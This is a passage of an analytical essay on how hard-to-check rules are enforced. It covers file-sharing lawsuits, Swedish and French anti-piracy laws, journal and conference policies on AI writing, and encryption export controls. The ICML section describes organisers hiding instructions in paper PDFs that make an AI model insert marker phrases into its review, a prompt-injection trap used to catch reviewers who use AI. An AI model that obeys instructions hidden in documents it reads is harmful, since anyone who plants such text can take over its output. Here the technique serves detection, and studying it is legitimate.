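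Acemoglu and Jackson then add a second generation to explain why gradual tightening may work. Young people deal with older ones, who keep the habits they formed under the previous law. If the cap drops overnight from 50 songs to 10, an older person used to copying 50 has no reason to report a newcomer who does the same, because forcing the newcomer down to 10 would only create a mismatch between them. Newcomers foresee this and ignore the law. If the cap comes down a little at a time, each generation gives up so little by obeying that even a small risk of official detection is enough to make it comply, and the next generation starts from a lower norm.

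VoxEU's *Social norms and enforcement laws*, a plain-language summary of the work, gives smoking as an example of the gradual route. Governments banned it first in places such as restaurants and cinemas, and later in shared and private offices. Duelling is the opposite case. Louis XIII outlawed it in France in 1626, and his successor, Louis XIV, even executed officers who took part. French officers still fought an estimated 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of his reign. Almost everyone who saw a duel belonged to the circle that approved of it.

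Private enforcement also weakens when offenders can seek one another out, as smugglers do. A forum for trading sexual deepfakes, for example, consists almost entirely of people who won't report anyone. The model's gradual approach also mostly fails to reach someone who generates images alone, because it relies on the authorities detecting at least some offences without help.

### Spillovers to other laws

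A very strict law can also protect people who break other laws. Someone with pirated films on a laptop may hesitate to hand it to the police as evidence of a more serious crime. Acemoglu and Jackson show that a harsh rule against a common, minor offence can weaken the enforcement of a more important rule in this way. A moderate rule can strengthen that enforcement, because it gives people a reason to obey the law so that they can still report others.

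Janice Nadler proposed a psychological version of this idea, in which a law that seems unjust reduces people's respect for law in general. In experiments reported in her *Flouting the Law* (2002), participants who learned of laws they considered unjust were more willing to break unrelated laws than participants who learned of laws they considered just. The unrelated offences included traffic violations, petty theft and copyright infringement. However, participants only reported what they would be willing to do.

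In *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, Goerg, Himmler and König (2024) observed people's behavior in the laboratory and in the field, and found that those who saw others break one norm became more likely to break a different one, especially if the two norms seemed similar. If this holds for AI content, a widely ignored ban on harmless images might make people take a ban on sexual deepfakes less seriously. That would be a reason to keep the banned category narrow.

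### Suing file sharers in the United States

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) announced in June 2003 that it would sue individual file sharers, and filed its first suits that September. Over about five years it sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. *RIAA Sues More U.S. File Sharers As Study Shows Infringement In Decline* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2004) reports early settlements of about $3,000 each. Roughly seven to eight million households were downloading music over peer-to-peer networks at the time, so a household's chance of being targeted was about one in 1,200 a year, and its expected penalty was about $2.50 a year.

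Many file sharers still responded to legal threats. *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity* (Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues, 2006) tracked 2,056 users of Kazaa, then the most popular file-sharing network, from March 2003 to March 2004 without contacting them. Most of those who had shared many files cut the number they offered, typically by more than 90%. Most lighter sharers also cut back, typically to a third of their original level. When a court ruled in December 2003 against revealing sharers' identities, those who still used the network began to use it more often, which suggests that they were paying attention to the risk.

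Even after these cuts, a lot of music remained on the network, because a few people can supply everyone else. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some users had moved to rival networks. Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012), a blog post that quotes the study at length, argues that users moved to rival networks for years afterwards and that the lawsuits therefore failed.

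Surveys show a similar pattern among downloaders. The share of online Americans who said they downloaded music fell by half after the suits began, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (2004). Some people may have kept downloading but stopped admitting it to telephone interviewers. By the spring of 2004, the number of downloaders had climbed from 18 million back to 23 million, though this count included customers of legal shops such as iTunes. Nearly six million former downloaders said they had stopped because of the lawsuits.

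The number of file-sharing households rose from 6.9 million in April 2003 to 7.8 million in March 2007, according to IP-Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008). But the number of homes with broadband more than doubled over the same period, so the music industry's lawsuits may have slowed the growth. The RIAA also said the suits had taught people that sharing was illegal. They seem to have done less to persuade anyone that it was wrong. *Lesson Spurned*, a study of how music pirates reacted to the prosecutions, notes that in the few existing studies most downloaders showed little awareness of wrongdoing.

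### Sweden: the same rule with a higher risk

Sweden's IPRED law, which took effect on 1 April 2009, raised the risk of punishment for illegal file sharing without changing what was illegal. The law, named after a European directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, allowed copyright holders to ask a court to make internet providers reveal who was behind an IP address. Before that, copyright holders had no practical way to identify individual file sharers.

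Swedish internet traffic fell by almost 40% that day. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and estimated that the law reduced traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over the first six months. After that, the effects almost completely disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak. Internet providers had challenged the law in court, and copyright holders were waiting for the outcome before using it widely. Sherman described the same decay of initial deterrence in police crackdowns. The law may not account for all of the change in the first six months, since a Swedish court also sentenced four men behind The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, to a year in prison that April.

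Svensson and Larsson studied whether the law had changed norms as well as behavior. They surveyed 1,047 people aged 15 to 25 shortly before it took effect, and another 1,047 six months afterwards. They asked each respondent how strongly nine kinds of people, such as mothers, friends and teachers, objected to illegal downloading, and how much the respondent cared about each objection.

| Swedes aged 15–25 | Early 2009 | October 2009 |
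|---|---|---|
| Never download illegally | 21.6% | 38.9% |
| Download illegally every day | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| Think file sharing is wrong because it is illegal | 24.0% | 30.1% |
| How strongly others object (1 to 7) | 1.92 | 2.27 |
| How much those objections matter (1 to 7) | 2.39 | 2.56 |

To measure the strength of the norm, they multiplied the last two figures for each kind of person and divided by seven. The average was about 0.7 before the law and 0.8 after. A score below 1 counts as no norm. On the same scale, an earlier study measured the Swedish norm against speeding at 3.76 and the one against drink-driving at 4.80.

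Svensson and Larsson conclude that the law deterred people without affecting norms. The norm stayed very weak, but their own figures suggest that it strengthened a little. The average went up for all nine kinds of people on both questions. The reported significance levels match a test that compares nine averages with nine averages, as if nine people rather than a thousand had answered each survey. Such a test would easily miss a small change. The share who thought file sharing was wrong because it was illegal also rose by a statistically significant six points. Without a comparison country, though, nobody can say whether the law caused these changes. Fear is a plausible reason why people stopped sharing files, but the surveys didn't ask them why.

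In January 2012, 61% of Swedes in this age group were file sharing, almost the same share as in October 2009, according to The Local's *Support for file sharing remains high in Sweden* (2012). The number of young file sharers apparently hadn't recovered, even though traffic had. One reason may be that much of the new traffic came from legal streaming. The remaining file sharers may also have been copying more.

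*Compliance or Obscurity* (Larsson and Svensson, 2010) links the law to a change in young people's use of services that hide their identity online, and describes this as an unintended consequence. Svensson and Larsson warn that such tools also make other online crimes harder to investigate. Local generation already gives people this kind of protection, so a harsher law would do less to push them into hiding.

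### France: warnings before punishment

France warned people before punishing them. Under the HADOPI law of 2009, an agency sent a first warning by email and a second by registered post. After a third detection within a year, it could refer the case to a court, which could suspend the person's internet account for up to a month.

Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared iTunes sales in France with those in five other European countries. French sales followed the same trend as the others until March 2009, when France's graduated response law reached the National Assembly and Google searches for its name jumped. From then until May 2011, French sales were 22% to 25% higher than expected from sales in the other countries. The agency enforcing the law sent its first warnings only in September 2010, and no one had received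 a penalty by the end of the study, so if the law caused the rise, publicity must have been enough.

Several things weaken this result. Only one country adopted the law, so anything else that happened in France at the time could explain the difference. Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report On How French Three Strikes Law* (2012) proposes one such rival explanation, the spread of the iPhone, whose owners were likely to buy from iTunes. Danaher and colleagues answer this kind of objection by comparing types of music. Sales rose by 30% in rap and hip hop, which people pirated heavily, and by only 7% in genres such as classical and jazz. But on the study's most cautious statistical test, even the 30% rise could easily be due to chance. (The record industry's international federation paid Danaher to present the findings and write a non-technical version, though the research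 itself was independent.)

Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, studied individuals instead of sales. They first modeled how a rational pirate would behave. Since the first detection brings only a warning, someone who has never been warned loses nothing by starting to pirate, whatever the risk of detection. A higher risk should only make that person download less, to delay the warning. They then surveyed 2,000 people. Those who thought detection was more likely were no less likely to pirate, as the model predicted, but the pirates among them also didn't download any less, contrary to the model.

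The law covered only peer-to-peer networks. People who knew many other pirates tended to use channels that the agency didn't monitor, such as direct downloads. The agency also rarely carried out its threats. By the end of 2013 it had sent 2.4 million first warnings, and 54 cases had led to legal action, about one for every 44,000 warnings.

A one-time survey can't show how much people would have pirated without the law, and experienced pirates may have learned that the risk was low, which would hide a deterrent effect on beginners. Both studies may also be right. Arnold and colleagues suggest that French sales rose because publicity about the law told people where to find music legally. In that case the law changed behavior mostly by drawing attention to a substitute, rather than through fear or disapproval.

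### Harsh penalties and backlash

American courts ordered several file sharers to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars or more for a few dozen songs. *Copyright Backlash* (2011), by the legal scholar Ben Depoorter and two psychologists, reported experiments in which harsh enforcement made frequent file sharers more hostile to copyright law. Severe penalties may therefore reduce copying while people fear them but weaken the social norm needed to discourage it once the fear fades.

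Swedish voting suggests the same thing. The Pirate Party, which campaigned for file sharing, won over 7% of the Swedish vote in the 2009 European elections, two months after IPRED took effect. The Pirate Bay verdict had angered many of the same voters, so it is hard to say how much of the party's support was a reaction to the law.

Not every penalty has this effect. Svensson and Larsson describe an experiment by Feldman and Nadler (2006) with American college students. Telling the students about the law without mentioning a sanction didn't change their view of the norm. But they expected file sharing to become less acceptable if offenders faced a shaming penalty, and they were less willing to do it themselves if they could lose access to the university network. Temporary loss of access is a mild punishment that fits the offence, and a university can impose it without a trial. For a practice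 this common, stating the law seems not to have been enough without a credible penalty.

### Streaming and site blocking

Licensed streaming gave people an easier way to get what they had been pirating. A listener with a free Spotify account no longer had to search for files, wait for downloads or worry about viruses. Spotify launched in Sweden six months before IPRED, and streaming accounted for much of the recovery in Swedish traffic over the following year.

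According to the EU Intellectual Property Office, which tracks visits to pirate sites, access to pirated music fell by about four-fifths between 2017 and 2020, while access to pirated films fell by about two-thirds and to pirated television by about two-fifths. The overall decline then stopped. In 2023 the average internet user in the EU still accessed pirated content about ten times a month, and roughly half of this was television.

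The law's message about copying is the same for songs and television series, so it can't explain why music piracy fell so much further. Legal alternatives are a better explanation. One music subscription covers nearly everything a listener might want, whereas television viewers may need several to follow the programmes their friends discuss. This comparison is not an experiment, and other differences between the two markets may matter too, but it is stronger evidence for the effect of legal alternatives than for the effect of norms.

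Site blocking made piracy less convenient. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, but most of its users seem to have found other pirate sites or ways around the block. The economists Danaher, Smith and Telang found no rise in the use of legal services after that order. The use of legal video services did rise when the courts had 19 sites blocked in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. Blocking seems to work when it affects so many sites at once that finding another is more trouble than paying, and it also depends on there being a legal alternative.

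### Common practices, lawful substitutes and AI content

Copyright law was hard to enforce because, by the time the RIAA sued anyone, millions of households were sharing files, few of their friends objected, and most potential witnesses were doing it themselves. A law against creating sexual deepfakes has a better chance of working if, as surveys suggest, most people disapprove of making them and few have done it. Daniel's friend probably has no such images to hide and can report him safely. But in a school where half a class has tried an undressing app, many potential witnesses are offenders too, as with file sharing, and may keep quiet to protect themselves. This is a reason to pass such laws before a practice spreads and to let minor offenders come forward as witnesses without punishment. Acemoglu and Jackson's model implies that such an amnesty would greatly increase reporting.

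The prospects for a lawful substitute are worse than they were for music. The music industry could sell people the songs they had been pirating, but nobody can lawfully sell Daniel a sexual image of a colleague who hasn't agreed to it. A user who only wants pornography can generate pictures of fictional adults, which is legal in many places. This option might draw away people with no particular victim in mind, but it would do little to deter those who want to humiliate or possess a specific person.

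Other forbidden uses of local models are more like music piracy. Someone who imitates a famous singer's voice or a film studio's characters at home might switch to a licensed service if it were cheap and worked better, even if no one could monitor their computer.

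## Rules on AI writing in journals and peer review

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, publishers, conferences and universities have made rules about using AI to write. A journal can't see whether a researcher asked a chatbot for a paragraph, whichever computer the model runs on. But anyone can search published papers for statistical traces of AI, which makes these rules the best measured of the AI rules that are hard to check.

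Journals and conferences set these rules themselves, so the rules are not laws. A conference can make people agree to a rule before they take part, set traps to catch those who break it, and reject their papers without going to court. It can also assign different rules to different people at random, which a parliament could hardly do with a criminal offence. But breaking a journal's policy carries none of the stigma of a crime, and few researchers object to all AI help. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had assessed papers for a large machine-learning conference. At least 93% of each group they compared would let reviewers use AI for something.

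### Journals that ask authors to disclose AI use

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 leading journals and over 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could find.

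To estimate how much of the text came from AI, they relied on the fact that AI models overuse certain adjectives. If a share *α* of the text comes from AI, a word's overall frequency should be

*f* = (1 − *α*) × *h* + *α* × *m*

where *h* is its frequency in human writing and *m* its frequency in AI writing. Suppose people use a word 10 times in every 100,000 words, AI models use it 50 times, and it appears 18 times in a set of papers. Then *α* is (18 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 20%. (These numbers are invented, and the real method finds the share that best fits many adjectives at once.) The result describes a group of papers. It can't show whether a particular author used AI, or distinguish polished sentences from ghostwritten ones.

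From 2023 the AI share rose at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. Most of the policies didn't prohibit AI use, so the similar rise doesn't mean they failed. An author who uses a chatbot and discloses it follows the rule and still adds to the AI share. There were too few journals with outright bans to analyse separately, so the result provides very little evidence about whether bans work.

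He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so a journal that introduced one in December 2024 counts as having had it all along. Papers can take many months to appear. Both problems would make an effect harder to see.

Disclosure is a fairer test of the policies. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text the researchers examined, only 76 disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but the estimated AI share was still about 40 times as high. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so there is no sign that the policies prompted the disclosures. The search missed some statements because it covered only the methods and acknowledgements, and a few journals ask for disclosure in a cover letter or submission form.

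He and Bu think the policies may be slowly making some researchers more open about using AI. That's possible, but AI use was also growing, so disclosures would have become more common even if users were no more willing to disclose.

How a journal asks about AI use seems to affect whether authors disclose it. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, makes authors answer a question about AI when they submit. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts. The rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. The two studies cover different papers, but the gap is large. An author who wants to hide AI use can ignore a guideline by saying nothing, but has to lie in answer to a direct question. Many probably still do. The American Association for Cancer Research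 (AACR) also made disclosure compulsory, and fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, according to a news report quoted by infoDOCKET (2025).

Avi Staiman, who runs an editing company and trains researchers to use AI, writes in The Scholarly Kitchen that researchers don't disclose AI use mainly because they fear an editor or reviewer will hold it against them. Others stay silent because they know publishers don't check carefully. His company increasingly gets requests to remove the signs of AI from a text, much as some Swedish file sharers turned to services that hid their identity. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, is more critical of authors who don't disclose. "I would describe it as a lie," he told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. He wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary.

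The wording of a rule may also affect how honest people are about using AI. For *Wording Matters* (2026), Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers about university AI rules. A rule that called passing off AI text as one's own "academic dishonesty" could lead students to hide their AI use, while one that made them accountable for inaccurate or biased content could encourage them to disclose it.

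### A ban for reviewers at cancer journals

Outright bans are more common in peer review, where researchers assess each other's submitted papers. In late 2023 the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) prohibited reviewers for its journals from using generative AI. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran 29,544 reviewer comments from ten of the journals through an AI detector. It flagged only four of 12,908 comments written before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms should be rare.

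They report that detections fell by more than 50% in the last quarter of 2023, after the ban. But their counts fell from 46 before the ban to 34 after it, a drop of 26%. A drop of that size could easily be due to chance, although detections had been rising until then, so the ban may have prevented more than the raw difference suggests. The rise then resumed, and in 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments, or 4.8%. This resembles the way initial deterrence fades after a police crackdown, but without a comparison to similar journals that had no ban, it is weak evidence even that the ban had an initial effect.

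Reviewers elsewhere also ignore such rules. In a survey by IOP Publishing, a scientific publisher, more than a third of respondents admitted using AI to write or improve their reviews, which many publishers forbid.

### A randomised ban at a machine-learning conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) provided a much better test in 2026, when its organisers set two rules for reviewers of its main research papers. The strict rule banned AI language models, apart from incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers. The permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

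Reviewers first said which rule they preferred, and about half were willing to accept either. The organisers randomly assigned 1,008 of these flexible reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. Kim and colleagues then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They also tested samples from reviewers who got the rule they wanted.

| Reviewers | Reviews classed as human-written |
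|---|---|
| Randomly assigned to the ban | 48.2% |
| Randomly assigned to the permissive rule | 35.4% |
| Preferred the ban and got it | 59.0% |
| Preferred the permissive rule and got it | 29.0% |

The top two rows are the best evidence so far that a hard-to-check AI rule changes what people do in private. The ban cut the share of reviews with detectable AI text from 64.6% to 51.8%, a reduction of about a fifth. About half of the reviews written under the ban still apparently broke a rule the reviewers had accepted. The true level of rule-breaking is uncertain, because detectors often classify human writing that AI has only polished as AI-written, and some reviewers may have used a permitted grammar checker. But such errors affect both groups, so they are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

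The bottom two rows show why random assignment matters. Among reviewers who got the rule they wanted, the gap between the two rules is 30 points, more than twice the gap between the randomised groups. Much of that gap presumably exists because different kinds of people choose each rule. Anyone who compared only these volunteers would credit the ban with restraint that the reviewers would have shown without it.

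In the anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, well below the detector's figure. This may be because the survey excluded people the organisers had already caught and attracted many of the most highly rated reviewers. Under the permissive rule, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it explicitly prohibited, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The looser rule therefore did not guarantee compliance, though the reviewers under it were also keener on AI. Those who admitted doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known which uses were allowed.

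Many respondents doubted that ICML could enforce any such rule, but this rarely changed what they wanted. Of the 723 who commented on what the policy should be if reviewers didn't fully comply, 315 said their preference would stay the same and 29 said it would change. Some of the 29 wanted a complete ban because they thought any permitted use would gradually expand. Others wanted to drop restrictions that "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

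### What the hidden check caught

ICML's organisers also hid instructions in each paper's PDF that an AI model would detect but a human reader wouldn't see. These told the model to include two particular phrases in its review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of picking any given pair is less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both had almost certainly come from a model.

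*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check found AI use in 795 reviews by 506 people under the ban. These were about 1% of all the conference's reviews, or 1.5% of those under the ban. Of these people, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them. The organisers also removed from the pool 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

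These figures are a lower bound on rule-breaking. The trap worked only if someone gave the whole PDF to a model and pasted the answer into the review with both phrases intact. It missed people who asked the model questions, rewrote its answer or removed the instructions, and the models didn't always follow the instructions. The method was also public for almost the entire review period, so reviewers could have known about it.

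ICML also applied the ban only to reviewers who had asked for it or said they would accept it, and never to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive rule. Some may have accepted it reluctantly, since authors who wanted an AI-free review of their own paper had to be willing to review without AI. Still, a ban on everyone would probably have produced more violations.

A rough calculation shows that breaking the rule was risky. About 11,000 reviewers were under the ban. If 22.5% of those who escaped the trap had used AI, as in the survey, ICML caught about 18% of offenders. If half of the 53,000 reviews under the ban contained AI text, as the detector's results suggest, it caught only 3% of offending reviews. Both rates are far above the one in 10,000 assumed for Daniel's evening at his computer, and offenders could lose a paper that had taken months to write, a penalty ICML had warned of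 in its policy. The ban was therefore not practically unenforceable in the strict sense, and fear may explain part of its effect.

A hidden check works best the first time. Some survey respondents called this one "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it. The 497 rejections may still make future reviewers more cautious if they think the organisers have another hidden check.

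### Promises in place of monitoring

ICML's reviewers had also promised to follow the rule. People who make such a promise can't claim they didn't know the rule, and if they break it, they have to see themselves as dishonest as well as disobedient. A promise can therefore work when nobody is watching, at least on people who care about keeping promises.

Among reviewers who didn't use AI and explained why, 61.7% mentioned the policy. Others gave reasons that would hold without a policy. About 22% wanted to keep their own judgement or take responsibility for the review, and about 12% thought reviewing was a job for humans. One wanted reviewers to read papers themselves and thought it only fair to do the same for others. These people had internalised something close to the rule, so the ban may have had little effect on whether they used AI.

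The ICML trial can't show how much the promise affected compliance, because reviewers in both groups had agreed to follow whichever rule they were assigned, and those under the ban also faced a penalty. Also, two months after the review period, almost 10% of the reviewers surveyed said they were unsure which rule had applied to them.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested a promise with no threatened penalty. The researchers told 50 paid survey takers that they needed the opinions of real people, and asked them to "agree to complete this survey without AI assistance". Suspected AI use was 8% in the ordinary version and zero in this one, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. The test also didn't separate the effect of the promise from that of the polite explanation.

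Nobody asks Daniel to promise anything before he generates an image. A model host could ask him when he downloads the file, but clicking a box for an anonymous website is a much weaker commitment than a reviewer's promise to colleagues who know their name. Reviewers also want to keep their relationship with the conference.

### AI bans in classrooms and online communities

Teachers face the same problem with homework. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) compares keystroke records from an introductory programming course before and after it allowed AI. Students pasted more text once AI was allowed, which suggests the earlier ban had reduced AI use without ending it. However, the software didn't record where the pasted text came from, and because the comparison is between different semesters, better or more familiar AI tools could explain part of the rise.

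Teachers used hidden instructions to catch two or three students in the data visualisation course described in *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026). Cases became rarer during the semester, but the teachers couldn't tell whether students were breaking the rule less or hiding it better. Asking students directly also has limits. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025) describes a pilot study of a computer science class of 120. Over 25% of those who answered an anonymous survey admitted AI plagiarism, but only one student agreed to an interview.

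Direct supervision makes a clearer difference. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares how long students spent on maths word problems, which a chatbot can easily answer, and graph problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot. After ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems in unsupervised tests fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, there was no detectable change.

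Moderators can also enforce a ban on text that people post. Eighteen communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had banned AI-generated content by April 2023. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared them with similar communities that had no ban. After the bans, contributors wrote longer answers that took more effort, and a smaller share of questions got an accepted answer within the usual time. Both changes suggest that people relied less on AI, but they appeared only in communities outside science and technology. Moderators there deleted posts and suspended some accounts, so the study did not test an unenforced rule.

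Universities have mostly responded by loosening their rules rather than watching students more closely. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) examined 55 university policy documents and found that most allow AI under certain conditions. Only one requires staff to use AI detectors, while 16 avoid or ban them. Some scientific institutions now punish what they can see in the finished text. In May, Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported that arXiv, the largest host of papers not yet peer reviewed, would ban scientists for a year if their work contained invented references or other obvious AI output. The rule would not affect an author who uses AI in private and checks every reference.

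## Encryption export controls: a rule that changed products but not access

In the 1990s the United States required companies to get a licence before exporting strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Companies could still sell encryption of any strength at home. The rule is a close historical parallel to a tool ban because it applied to suppliers, unlike the AI rules of journals and conferences, which apply to writers. Individuals got around it fairly easily, but large software companies obeyed it, often by weakening their products for customers at home as well as abroad.

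### Why the law treated software as a weapon

Until the 1970s, the most advanced cryptography served mainly soldiers, diplomats and spies. US law put encryption on the Munitions List, which consists mostly of weapons, so exporting it required the State Department's approval. The government mainly wanted to protect signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications, which is much less useful if the messages are unreadable.

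The fullest contemporary assessment is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee of outside experts. The committee concluded that the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since senior intelligence officials accepted that they could not stop it for good. The other was to let the government monitor and influence what companies built, because any firm that wanted a licence had to show officials its product.

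In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to treat mass-market programs more leniently if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. Someone without the key can search for it by trying every possible key, as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did in January 1996 with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long that machine would have needed to try every key of a given length. On average, it would have found the right one in half that time.

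| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

A 128-bit key is about three times as long as a 40-bit key, but finding it takes 2⁸⁸ (roughly 3 × 10²⁶) times as much work. Faster computers soon make a 40-bit key useless but have almost no effect on the security of a 128-bit key. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

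### How individuals got around it

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export limit. In June 1991 he gave it to friends to put on the internet. One of them posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, with the label "US only". Zimmermann (2001) recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he had believed the label controlled where the posting went, but that it had little effect. Volunteers around the world offered to improve the program, and by September 1992 it was available in about ten foreign languages.

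Customs agents contacted Zimmermann in February 1993, according to a profile by the Internet Hall of Fame, and prosecutors convened a grand jury. After three years they closed the case without charging anyone or explaining why. *News Release*, by Zimmermann's lawyer Philip Dubois (1996), suggests that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a court would rule that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the controls were unconstitutional. By dropping the case, prosecutors avoided both rulings and could still threaten others with charges. Dubois warned that exporting encryption was still illegal and that people who did it would probably be prosecuted.

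The investigation may have helped PGP. In *Author's preface to the book* (1995), Zimmermann wrote that the program's "forbidden" flavor made it more popular and that press coverage of his case helped it spread. That would be a backlash in the sense used here, but the only evidence is his impression. PGP was also free and met a need few other products did, so it might have spread as quickly without the publicity.

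The law did frighten some of the people who made the program. The same preface thanks contributors by name but leaves out Hal Finney, who had worked on the second version. Zimmermann later explained that it had not been safe to mention Finney because he lived within easy reach of American prosecutors. Zimmermann also felt he could not say publicly that he wanted PGP to spread worldwide, because prosecutors could have used this as proof of intent. The law deterred identifiable developers in the United States, but a user in Oslo or Bucharest had little to fear from it.

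Activists then found a legal route. The controls covered software but not printed books, and Zimmermann thought the government would have political difficulty banning the export of a book that anyone could read in a library. MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of a program, as a book in 1995. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how, for the fifth version in 1997, activists carried 12 volumes with 6,000 pages of code to Norway and scanned them back into a computer. People who just wanted the program hardly needed this effort, because a copy had already appeared on a Dutch server even though MIT tried to turn foreign visitors away from its download page.

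Even people who wanted to obey the law could find it absurd. Until 1996, an American who took a laptop with strong encryption on a business trip needed a temporary export licence, though a disk containing encryption software looks like any other disk. The government issued the final rule exempting such travellers two years after promising it.

People abroad could also get encryption from other sources. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard of the time. The researchers judged the foreign products about as good as American ones on average. Part of their funding came from Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, but there is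 little doubt that so many products existed.

A count of products doesn't show how many people used them, though. A National Research Council committee was more cautious about an earlier version of this survey, whose compilers had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products. Manuals and brochures suggested that some were poorly designed, including a British program that let users choose a single-character key. The committee did not think comparable American products were better on average. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption software from the internet, but the committee expected most organisations to prefer products with built-in encryption and a reputable company behind them. Very few foreign firms sold such products.

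### Why companies complied

Software companies, like most suppliers, were easy for officials to find and punish. They also had a strong reason to make exportable products, because about half of American information technology firms' sales were abroad.

Netscape made two versions of Navigator, then a leading web browser. The boxed version sold in American and Canadian shops supported 128-bit encryption. The downloadable version was limited to 40 bits because foreigners could download it too. Americans were free to use the stronger version, but far more used the weaker one because it was easier to get. When a French researcher broke a 40-bit message sent with Netscape's software, the company replied in *key challenge* (1996) that its American products already had better security, and asked readers to lobby against the export controls.

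Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not. Those who kept it had weak encryption because it was the default, although nobody had forbidden them to use strong encryption.

Vendors could write a second version of a program fairly cheaply, but marketing and supporting it cost more. The committee concluded that the controls pushed major vendors towards a "lowest common denominator" product they could sell both at home and abroad. The FBI told the committee that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption within the United States, where the law did not limit it.

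In 1996, Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, accepted a compromise for the international edition of Notes, its office collaboration program. Foreign customers got 64-bit keys, as American customers already had, but the program encrypted 24 of the bits so that the US government could recover them. The government then had to guess only 40 bits, while anyone else had to guess all 64, which takes about 17 million (2²⁴) times as much work. "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution," the program's developer, Ray Ozzie, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

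Uncertainty led some firms to do more than the law required. Officials decided many applications case by case, sometimes for classified reasons they could not share with the applicant, and no independent body heard appeals. One company removed all the cryptography from a product, including identity-checking features that the law treated leniently. Another avoided building its software from separable parts, because officials might object that foreign customers could swap in stronger encryption. Delays also hurt firms. One had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had called the application "no problem". The committee thought small companies, which had no legal staff, were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

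A few firms moved the work abroad instead. C2Net developed its encryption software offshore, and its founder later wrote that most other companies "opted to sell broken products to their overseas customers", according to Financial Cryptography (2008). Foreign competitors took some of the business. Brokat, a German firm, offered banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers provided. A government advisory committee estimated that Brokat had half of the European internet banking market by 1998, according to Hoffman and colleagues.

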